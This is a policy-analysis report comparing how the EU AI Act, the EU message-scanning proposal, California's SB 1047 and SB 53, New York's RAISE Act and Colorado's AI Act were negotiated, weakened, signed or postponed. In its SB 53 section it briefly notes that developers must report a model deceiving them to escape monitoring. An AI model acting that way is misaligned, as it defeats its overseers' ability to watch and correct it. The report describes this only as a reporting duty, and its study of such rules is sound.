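Negotiators settled the text in about 36 hours of talks between 6 and 8 December 2023. The three governments won several concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and many openly published models are exempt from some duties. The law presumes a model belongs to the most powerful group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold that probably only a few American models had passed at the time. Parliament kept binding duties and fines, and in return accepted wider exceptions for police use of live facial recognition, which governments cared about a great deal.

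The calendar helped the AI Act pass. Spain's presidency ended on 31 December, and Parliament's last session before the June 2024 elections was in April. Lawyers and translators needed much of the time in between to prepare the final text. If talks had continued after the elections, they would have involved new negotiators and a different presidency. Governments that wanted most of the Act therefore risked losing time, and perhaps the whole deal, if they held out over one chapter.

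France, Germany and Italy needed a fourth country to form a blocking minority against the AI Act. France kept pressing for changes in January 2024, but Germany's coalition agreed to support the act at the end of the month. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it on 2 February, and Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46.

The rules for general-purpose models were a late addition, so legislators could weaken them without changing the rest of the AI Act. This made agreement easier but left the rules somewhat weaker. After the Act was adopted, Parliament voted in June 2026 to delay large parts of it, according to Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026).

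### Message scanning: a shared aim and a disputed method

Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, authorities could order a messaging service to search its users' messages for child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal "chat control". The search could cover material of different kinds:

- **Known images.** Software converts each image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints from confirmed abuse material.
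- **New images.** No fingerprint exists yet, so an AI system estimates whether an image shows abuse.
- **Grooming.** Software looks for patterns in conversations that suggest an adult is approaching a child for sex.

Matching known abuse images produces few mistakes, but the other methods can only estimate whether material is abusive. Suppose a service carries a billion images a day, of which 1,000 show new abuse, and its software wrongly flags one innocent image in 1,000. It would flag about a million innocent images every day, or 1,000 for each image of new abuse.

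Encryption raises a harder problem. With *end-to-end encryption*, which WhatsApp and Signal use, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so a service can scan messages only on a user's device, before encryption or after decryption. Supporters of this *client-side scanning* point out that abusers also use encrypted services. Opponents reply that software able to look for one kind of content can look for others, and that hostile states could exploit it, a risk the Dutch intelligence service warned its government about in 2024. In a 2021 paper summarised in the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

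Governments therefore agreed on the aim but disagreed over how to weigh child protection against privacy and security. Individual governments were also divided internally, since interior ministers are responsible for catching offenders and other ministers for civil rights or cybersecurity. The Council's own lawyers warned in April 2023 that general scanning of private messages might violate the core of the right to privacy. Parliament agreed on a position that November that excluded encrypted messages and allowed scanning orders only against suspects, with a judge's approval.

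The Council took two years longer. From 2024, four presidencies in a row offered different compromises.

| Presidency | Offer on private messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, early 2024 | Users must accept scanning of images and videos, or lose the ability to send them | Vote cancelled in June |
| Hungary, late 2024 | Compulsory scanning for known material only | No qualified majority |
| Poland, early 2025 | Voluntary scanning | Supporters of compulsory scanning refused |
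| Denmark, late 2025 | Compulsory scanning, then voluntary scanning | First version failed, second agreed in November |

Opponents of compulsory scanning could block a strict text, and Poland's failure shows that supporters were also numerous enough to block a mild one.

Germany's position was decisive because it has almost a fifth of the EU's population. Denmark planned a vote for October 2025, but on 8 October Germany announced that it would not support the Danish text, according to Digital Watch's *Denmark drops Chat Control proposal amid backlash*. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that opponents had a blocking minority, and Denmark cancelled the vote. According to heise online's *Denmark surprisingly abandons plans for chat control*, one of the Danish coalition parties had distanced itself from the plan, and German members of parliament complained that their government had not consulted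 them enough.

Denmark gave up compulsory scanning at the end of October, and the Council agreed on a position on 26 November. That position has no detection orders but would permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, notes that it keeps other parts of the proposal, including risk assessments, removal orders and a new EU agency. The Council was therefore able to drop the most disputed duty without abandoning the proposal, but it took three and a half years to do so. Many governments regarded compulsory detection as the law's main purpose.

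### A lapse date that did not force a deal

Companies need a special exemption to scan private messages. In December 2020, a telecoms code brought messaging apps under the 2002 privacy directive and removed their legal basis for scanning. Legislators passed a temporary exemption in 2021. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo now use it, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). Legislators extended the exemption once, to 3 April 2026, to allow time to finish the permanent law.

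Denmark's justice minister, Peter Hummelgaard, cited this date when he dropped compulsory scanning, and it may have helped persuade other governments to accept a weaker law. It did not have the same effect on Parliament. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption by two years. On 11 March 2026 members backed a shorter and narrower extension by 458 votes to 103, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. The Council insisted on the Commission's version, and the talks failed five days after the vote. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported that a legal gap would follow.

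On 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, was "deeply disappointed", according to Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules* (2026). The exemption lapsed eight days later. A deadline puts pressure only on people who would be worse off if it passed, and most of the members who voted preferred no exemption to a broad one.

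The Council then used the voting rules to reverse the result. Encouraged by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, it adopted a first-reading position that would restore the exemption. Council documents show that the Cypriot presidency had warned governments in a June note that nobody had taken this step after Parliament had rejected a proposal. Adopting the position sent the law to a second reading, where a simple majority cannot reject or amend it.

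On 9 July, 314 members of the European Parliament voted to reject the Council's text and 276 voted to keep it. The rejection failed because it needed 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Members did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council accepted that change on 23 July, with only Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), France regretted the exclusion and asked the Council not to treat the temporary law as a model for the permanent one.

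The restored exemption, which runs until 3 April 2028, closed the legal gap but removed most of the pressure to finish the permanent law. The Cypriot presidency had foreseen this problem in its June note, writing that Parliament might accept voluntary scanning as a stopgap, while governments wanted to make it permanent.

### The position in late 2026

By June 2026, Parliament and the Council had provisionally agreed on most of the permanent regulation, including nearly all the rules for the new EU agency, but not on scanning. The German site netzpolitik.org reported that the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, brought no agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

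Parliament's negotiators want to allow searches only of specific users, for known material and with a judge's permission. The Irish presidency has no mandate to accept that. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish campaigner's account of a Council note, reports that some governments oppose orders against specific users, while others oppose orders that lead to indiscriminate scanning. A leaked German diplomatic cable from November, which the anoni.net community summarises, lists at least nine countries that want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming.

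Parliament's negotiators are also divided. The rapporteur, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, has reached compromises with the Council that the other groups' negotiators reject. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Ireland considered bypassing those negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups, though Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

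Even the protection of encrypted messages was in doubt again. On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a document in which Ireland proposed removing explicit protection for them from the rules on voluntary scanning. Ambassadors met the next day to prepare for a trilogue on 8 December, though Reuter thought it far from certain that the negotiators would finish then. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, urged Ireland to reach a deal "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Alexandersson thinks the Commission should withdraw the proposal but does not expect it to.

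### What a forecaster could have known

Four features help explain why the EU's data protection and AI laws passed while its message-scanning law is still pending. A forecaster could have seen some of these features when the Commission proposed the laws.

| Feature | GDPR | AI Act | Message scanning | Known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline or lapse date | Loose target of 2015 | Elections in June 2024 | Exemption lapsed in April 2026, restored to 2028 | The date, but not whether legislators will extend it |
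| Cost of having no law | Companies keep facing different national laws | Countries may write their own rules | Voluntary scanning loses its legal basis | Mostly |
| Disputed duty that legislators can cut | Many separate duties | Yes, the rules for general-purpose models | Yes, but it was the law's main purpose | Partly, from the draft |
| Focusing event | Snowden, 2013 | ChatGPT, 2022 | None as sudden | No |

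Three cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, and it is easy to explain an outcome after the fact. The deadline is the least convincing feature on its own, because the GDPR passed with only a loose one and the message-scanning law missed a firm one. Forecasters should therefore also ask who would lose if the deadline was missed. For the AI Act, the governments holding out would have lost a law they mostly wanted. For message scanning, governments, police and child protection groups lost out, while the members of Parliament who refused to extend the exemption could accept losing it.

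A law's draft text is useful but incomplete early evidence of which duties legislators can cut. The 2021 AI Act proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so nobody reading it could have predicted the dispute over them. The message-scanning proposal included the disputed duty from the start, so a reader could have predicted that dispute.

Forecasters can't predict when a focusing event will happen, but they can check whether a proposal is already pending when one does. Albrecht's committee had been working on the GDPR for more than a year before the Snowden disclosures, and the AI Act had been proposed 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. In both cases, legislators could respond by changing a draft they already had.

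## Why was California's first frontier AI bill vetoed and its second signed?

Two frontier AI safety bills in California are easier to compare than the EU's data protection, AI and message-scanning laws, which differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate what determined their outcomes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both California bills and aimed them at the same companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

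The legislature supported the two bills by similar margins. In the initial tally, the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), and SB 53 by 45 to 7, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). The Senate approved the final text of SB 1047 by 30 to 9, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a Senate vote of 29 to 8 for the final text of SB 53. Members who added their votes later raised SB 1047's Assembly total to 48, six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The governor's decision therefore accounts for the different outcomes.

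### What each bill required

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, while SB 53 requires them to publish how they manage the risk of a disaster and then do what they published. The table compares the final texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
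|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety testing | Test for severe harm before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish summaries of the assessments that the developer's own framework requires |
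| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the attorney general could sue for damages | No duty of care, no damages |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
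| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who handle the most serious risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

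Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Under SB 1047, the developer could not have released the model until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, and the attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of the test results and follow its own framework, and it allows the release if the framework does.

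The duty to report incidents also became much narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, whenever the theft demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Developers must report one type of incident even if no one is harmed: a model deceiving them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

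The penalties differ by more than the table shows. For a model that cost $200 million in computing power, the maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones. But those penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas California can fine a developer under SB 53 just for failing to publish a document.

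SB 53 also has duties that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027, the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the reports it has reviewed.

Legislators weakened SB 53 further. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a version with independent audits from 2030, a revenue threshold of $100 million and whistleblower protection for contractors. That version also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, while under the final law a state department only makes recommendations. By early September, legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, according to Transformer's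 *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

### Who supported and opposed them

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support without an endorsement | Endorsed it three weeks before the signing |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for a way to comply through other rules |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it "a positive step" once Newsom had signed |
| Trade associations | Opposed | Opposed |
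| Senior Democrats | Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress opposed | The state party supported it |

Opponents of SB 1047 objected most to liability. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), from a coalition of business groups, compared the bill to holding engine designers responsible for any dangerous car later built around their engine. That overstated the duty, because the final text required only reasonable care. But the coalition had identified a real problem for developers who let anyone download and modify their models. If somebody spent $1 million retraining such a model to remove its safeguards, the original developer would still have had duties for the altered copy. Responsibility would have passed to the person who modified the model only if they used a great deal of computing power and spent more than $10 million.

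In August 2024, Wiener tried to win over opponents by removing a penalty for perjury and softening the legal standard for developers, but OpenAI still opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Eight Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, warned that companies might move their incorporation elsewhere or withhold models from California. The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

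SB 53 had a broader list of supporters than SB 1047. Unions, the University of California and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media joined the AI safety organisations. The Senate's list of opponents from 9 September 2025 has eight business groups and no AI developer. Developers were still lobbying, however. Transformer reported that companies were raising objections in Wiener's office but seldom in public, and that Meta and AI investors had set up new political funds to fight regulation. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

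The trade associations opposed both bills with some of the same arguments. The Chamber of Progress objected both times to hypothetical risks and to thresholds based on computing power, although SB 53 demanded far less. Formal opposition from trade associations is therefore a poor guide to how demanding a bill is or whether it will become law.

### The governor's reasons and his experts

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He gave three main objections to SB 1047:

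- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be as dangerous.
- It ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions.
- It was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The first two objections apply to SB 53 as well. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and adds a revenue test, so its main duties cover even fewer developers. Its requirements also don't depend on where anyone uses a model. Either Newsom changed his mind about these points or they mattered less to him than the veto message implied.

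Only the third objection was addressed. Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier AI. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state set up a system for reporting incidents, and that whistleblowers get better protection. It also supported third-party assessments. The Senate had already passed Wiener's SB 53 by 37 votes to none, but that version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the report, Wiener rewrote the bill to match the recommendations.

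Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a "roadmap" and wrote that SB 53 built on it. In the Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders welcomed the law and wrote that it moves the state towards the principle of "trust but verify". However, legislators had by then removed the audits, which were the most direct means of verification.

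### Four explanations

The explanation with the most direct support is that the second bill imposed weaker duties. It dropped the first bill's liability, release ban, shutdown duty and audits. But the August 2024 amendments to the first bill show that weakening a bill is not enough by itself. They left the liability in place, and the main opponents did not change their position. The second bill seems to have been signed because it removed the few duties that developers feared most, not because it was less strict overall.

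Industry was divided over both bills, so division alone cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Musk and Anthropic had already broken with Google, Meta and OpenAI over SB 1047. The split widened in 2025, when Anthropic became the first large developer to endorse SB 53, which gave Newsom an answer to the charge that the law would drive AI companies away. But Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, after legislators had narrowed it, and did so partly because its duties were weaker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that his company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its tests could have become too rigid. Meta praised SB 53 after Newsom signed it, so that praise cannot have influenced his decision.

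Expert endorsement is the explanation that best fits Newsom's own account. He had commissioned the report, so vetoing a bill that followed it would have been awkward. But experts, including Bengio, had also supported SB 1047, so it probably mattered more that Newsom had chosen this group himself than that its members were experts. He could also have already wanted to sign a milder bill and appointed a panel likely to recommend one. Nothing public shows whether he would have signed SB 53 without the report.

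The last explanation is that SB 53 only required what the leading developers already did. The law's findings state that major developers had made published safety frameworks an industry practice, and its sponsors called the new duties "minimal" compared with what companies did voluntarily. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic already did the testing and disclosure the bill required. Yet Wiener had made the same argument for SB 1047, saying it would codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, likewise described most of SB 1047 as a duty to have, publish and follow a safety policy.

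Both bills shared a core that matched existing practice. SB 1047 added duties that did not match it, so this explanation largely restates the one about weaker duties. Practice had also moved closer to the law by September 2025, when most frontier developers except Meta had signed the EU's code of practice, which commits them to write safety frameworks. A Californian duty to publish such a framework therefore required less new work from them than it would have a year earlier.

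### What two bills can show

The author, the governor, the party in power, the size of the legislature's majority, the compute threshold and the hostility of the trade associations were all nearly the same for SB 1047 and SB 53, so none of them can explain why the first was vetoed and the second signed. Greater public attention can't have been what got SB 53 signed either, because SB 1047 was far more famous.

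Comparing the two bills cannot show which change led Newsom to sign the second, because several changes came together. SB 53 had weaker duties, a developer's endorsement and a supporting expert report, and each helped to produce the others. Circumstances outside California had changed too. In 2024 opponents could argue that the federal government was already acting, and the business coalition pointed to draft guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. A year later Newsom's office justified SB 53 by citing "the failure of the federal government" to pass a sensible policy.

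Newsom's political interests may also have played a part, though this can't be determined from the texts. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said of the governor in 2025 that "he needs money from the tech industry". If so, he needed it in both years, so that need alone doesn't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. He also signed 17 other AI bills around the time of the veto, according to the law firm Linklaters, which suggests that he objected to something in SB 1047 rather than to AI regulation in general.

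### New York did it in one bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047 and ended close to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The technology industry lobbied against New York's bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, whereas California's can only sign or veto a finished bill. Hochul signed the bill on that condition in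 December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment passed the state Senate by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki.

The amendment replaced much of the act with California's approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and reduced the penalties, but kept the main transparency duties. It also removed the release ban. New York's law remains stricter than SB 53 in two respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

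New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office opened its register for large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law uses California's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

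New York's experience strengthens the case that weaker duties mattered most. Accounts of the negotiations there mention lobbying, Hochul's objections and California's example, but no expert panel, and the bill still lost its ban on risky releases. New York is not an independent test, however, because Hochul could copy California's existing law. Before Newsom signed SB 53, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that his signature would make it politically easier for her to sign New York's bill.

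Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which applies from 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

MultiState counted 1,102 state bills on AI in 2025, of which only 12, in nine states, dealt with AI safety in this sense. Two of those, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, became law. Twelve bills is a small sample, but that rate of one in six is the nearest thing to a base rate for how often state frontier AI bills pass.

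### Did the sponsors give away too much?

Critics can argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act survived only because their sponsors gave up the duties that would have made a difference. Transformer pointed out that without audits, California would catch a developer breaking its promises mainly if someone inside the company spoke up. SB 53 also gives developers an incentive to promise little, because a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. It can relax that framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

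Defenders reply that disclosure makes stronger law possible later, for example through the courts. SB 53 creates no liability of its own, but it could make negligence easier to prove. If a model helped someone carry out an attack and the victims sued its developer, they would have to show that the developer did not take reasonable care. They could now cite competitors' published frameworks as evidence of what careful developers do.

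Disclosure could also give legislators evidence, through incident reports, risk summaries and whistleblowers. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence. The legislature already anticipated in SB 53's findings that the state may need further legislation for smaller developers. New York may be able to go further without a new act, because its financial regulator can add detail by regulation.

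The weak point in this argument is the definition of an incident. California and New York mostly require a report only after somebody has died or been injured, so the state may never learn of a stolen model or a narrowly avoided accident. Legislators who wait for the yearly summaries to justify a stricter law could find them almost empty, and opponents would cite that as proof that the law isn't needed. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which counted any theft of a model's weights as an incident, would have produced better evidence with little extra burden on developers.

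## What happens to ambitious laws after they are adopted?

New York's legislators removed the RAISE Act's ban on risky releases after passing the bill. Opponents of other technology laws have won changes even later, after the laws were signed but before their duties took effect. Political scientists have studied how often laws change after adoption, mainly in the United States, and their results help explain why this period is risky.

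### How long American laws last

American federal programmes are most at risk in their first decade. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, about a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. It found that a young programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. Over ten years, that adds up to a 34% to 40% chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 10% chance of ending outright. The risk grows when Congress changes party control, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

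These figures are only a loose guide to how regulations fare, because many federal programmes pay people who would notice if the money stopped, while a safety law mostly imposes costs.

Congress is most likely to repeal a major law outright when the majority party agrees on ideology and has recently returned from a long spell in the minority, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* The article describes a dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which Nathaniel Birkhead and Jordan Ragusa compiled from newspapers and reference works. For Republicans in 1995, who had just taken both chambers after decades of mostly Democratic control, a standard increase in party unity roughly tripled the estimated probability of repeal. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

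Amendment is more common than repeal and follows a different pattern. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that significant federal laws written by a strong, unified coalition lasted longer before Congress amended them than laws that emerged from a compromise between diverse groups. According to a summary of their follow-up project in Grantome, a database of research grants, less divisive and less complex laws also last longer. Laws that are both divisive and complex are more likely to end up in court.

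Patashnik, citing Birkhead and Ragusa, says that laws with support from both parties are less likely to be repealed. This and the finding about unified coalitions can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A party in full control can write a coherent law and block amendments while it stays in power, but once it loses power, a law with no supporters in the other party is an obvious target for repeal.

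How legislators write a law also affects how long it lasts. *The roots of legislative durability* analyses 268,935 provisions of federal law from 1789 to 2012 and finds that the most durable ones came out of long deliberation, usually in several committees, and did not pass in the last moments of a session. By that standard, the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models should have been fragile, because negotiators settled them in a rush near the end of a parliamentary term.

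### Does the EU dismantle its own laws?

Many scholars assumed that the EU could hardly cut its own laws, since the Commission, Parliament and most governments would all have to agree. *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2016) tested this on 19 environmental laws that the Commission or national governments had openly marked for cuts between 1992 and 2014. Legislators had reformed these laws 47 times. For each reform, Gravey and Jordan compared the old and new texts and recorded whether each instrument, such as a pollution limit or a reporting duty, had expanded, stayed the same or shrunk.

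They found some cuts in 16 of the 19 laws, but cutting was still the least common direction of change. Most instruments stayed as they were, and more grew than shrank. Outright removal of an instrument was the commonest kind of cut, at 12% of the cases the researchers recorded. The extremes were far apart:

- The 2006 Bathing Water Directive dropped 26 instruments, added ten and kept only six from the 1976 version.
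- The rules on shipping waste lost four instruments between 1984 and 2006 and gained 30.

A campaign to cut an EU law often results in both cuts and additions. The researchers studied only laws that politicians had targeted and then reformed, so their sample is little help in estimating how often the EU reopens laws in general. They also gave every change equal weight, although removing one strict limit can matter more than adding several reporting duties.

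The environmental laws also differed from recent AI laws in that most were well established when legislators reopened them. Based on the dates Gravey and Jordan list, the median law was first rewritten 12 years after adoption. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, about two years after adopting it in May 2024.

### What protects a law once it is working

Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* examines what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. He concludes that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it. Consumers or firms make investments that assume the law will continue, new groups gain a stake in it, and its opponents become weaker or more divided. He gives little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes, because interest groups matter more in the long run.

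**Investment in compliance** can turn a law's opponents into reluctant defenders. A firm that has hired auditors and redesigned its products has already paid much of the cost of complying. Repeal would not refund that money and would help competitors that had not spent it. But firms invest only if they expect the law to last, as Maltzman and Shipan's project summary points out.

Suppose a firm can prepare early for €2 million, or wait and pay €3 million for a rushed job if the duty applies and nothing if legislators drop it. Waiting is cheaper on average if the firm thinks the duty has less than a two-thirds chance of surviving. A serious proposal to postpone or cut the duty can lower firms' estimates below two-thirds. Firms then stop preparing, and when the deadline approaches they can truthfully tell legislators that they are not ready.

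A law's new beneficiaries defend it only once they receive its benefits. Patashnik's example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance reform. People saw some of its costs early, while some of its main benefits did not start for three or four years. The law survived, but Congress repealed the requirement to buy insurance, a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs. This problem is worse for frontier AI safety laws, because their main benefit is that a disaster does not happen. Patashnik sees a warning sign for any law when its beneficiaries are scattered and its short-term losses are concentrated.

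A new agency gives a law full-time staff who publish guidance, answer firms' questions and hear complaints. Firms learn to deal with the agency, and legislators who want to repeal the law must also decide what to do with the agency. It protects the law in these ways only if it is actually set up and staffed.

These protections can fail. The clean energy subsidies in the 2022 US Inflation Reduction Act won vocal supporters among the companies that received them, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in its analysis of the repeal that those supporters could not overcome opponents who made ending the subsidies a priority. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of American state referendums, also found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. It attributes their persistence to people losing interest in a question after the vote. If that is right,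 a law is safest when nobody is trying to reopen it, and a distant start date makes it more vulnerable because the approaching deadline revives the dispute.

### The danger period

A law is vulnerable between adoption and taking effect because it already faces all of its opponents but has few of the protections that come with use. Firms have spent little on it, the regulator may not have opened, and nobody has benefited yet, so postponing it takes nothing visible away from anyone. Opponents can also predict costs of any size, because there is no experience yet to contradict them.

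| Rules | Planned time from adoption to application | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 3 months | Started on time |
| AI Act, general-purpose AI rules | 14 months, and 26 to enforcement | Both started on time |
| Colorado AI Act | 20 months | Postponed, then replaced |
| GDPR | 25 months | Started on time |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for stand-alone systems | 26 months | Postponed by 16 months |

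A law can survive a long gap between adoption and application. The GDPR's gap was 25 months, and the law was not changed in that time. Because it replaced an older directive, companies already had privacy staff and member states already had data protection authorities. The two sets of rules that legislators postponed required many firms to start something new.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the gap, because legislators allow more time for heavier duties, which would meet more resistance on any timetable. Five sets of rules are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the duties.

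### Colorado: replaced before it started

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. The law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems rather than to address frontier AI safety. It applied to the developers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or medical care, and to the organisations that used them.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act but warned that it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it. According to DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), he soon set up a working group to propose changes. In August 2025, legislators delayed the law's start date from February to June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued in federal court to stop the law. The federal government, which was by then opposing state AI laws more broadly, supported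 the suit.

In April 2026 the court froze enforcement of Colorado's law without ruling it invalid, as the state's attorney general and xAI had jointly requested. The freeze was to last until 14 days after the court decided xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and it also covered any replacement that legislators passed in that session. Firms therefore had no immediate reason to prepare. Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May, after both chambers passed it by overwhelming majorities.

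| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Removed |
| Run a risk management programme and assess a system's impact | Yes | Removed |
| Notify the attorney general of certain risks | Yes | Removed |
| Tell people when an automated system helps decide about them | Yes | Kept |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Kept |
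| Let people correct their data and ask for human review | Yes | Kept |
| Give organisations that use a system documentation about it | Yes | Kept in reduced form |

Suppose an employer's software gives low scores to applicants who have taken time off to care for children. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for such problems before an applicant complained. Under SB 189, the employer must disclose that it uses the software and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain the software's part in the decision. The applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the employer has to provide this only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Each applicant sees only their own decision, so a pattern affecting thousands could easily go unnoticed.

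SB 189 also narrows the scope by applying only where a system's output "materially influences" a decision and exempting many routine tools. Until 2030, firms normally get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks a correction is possible. Existing discrimination law still applies, but developers are generally not liable when a customer uses their system in a way the developer did not intend. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

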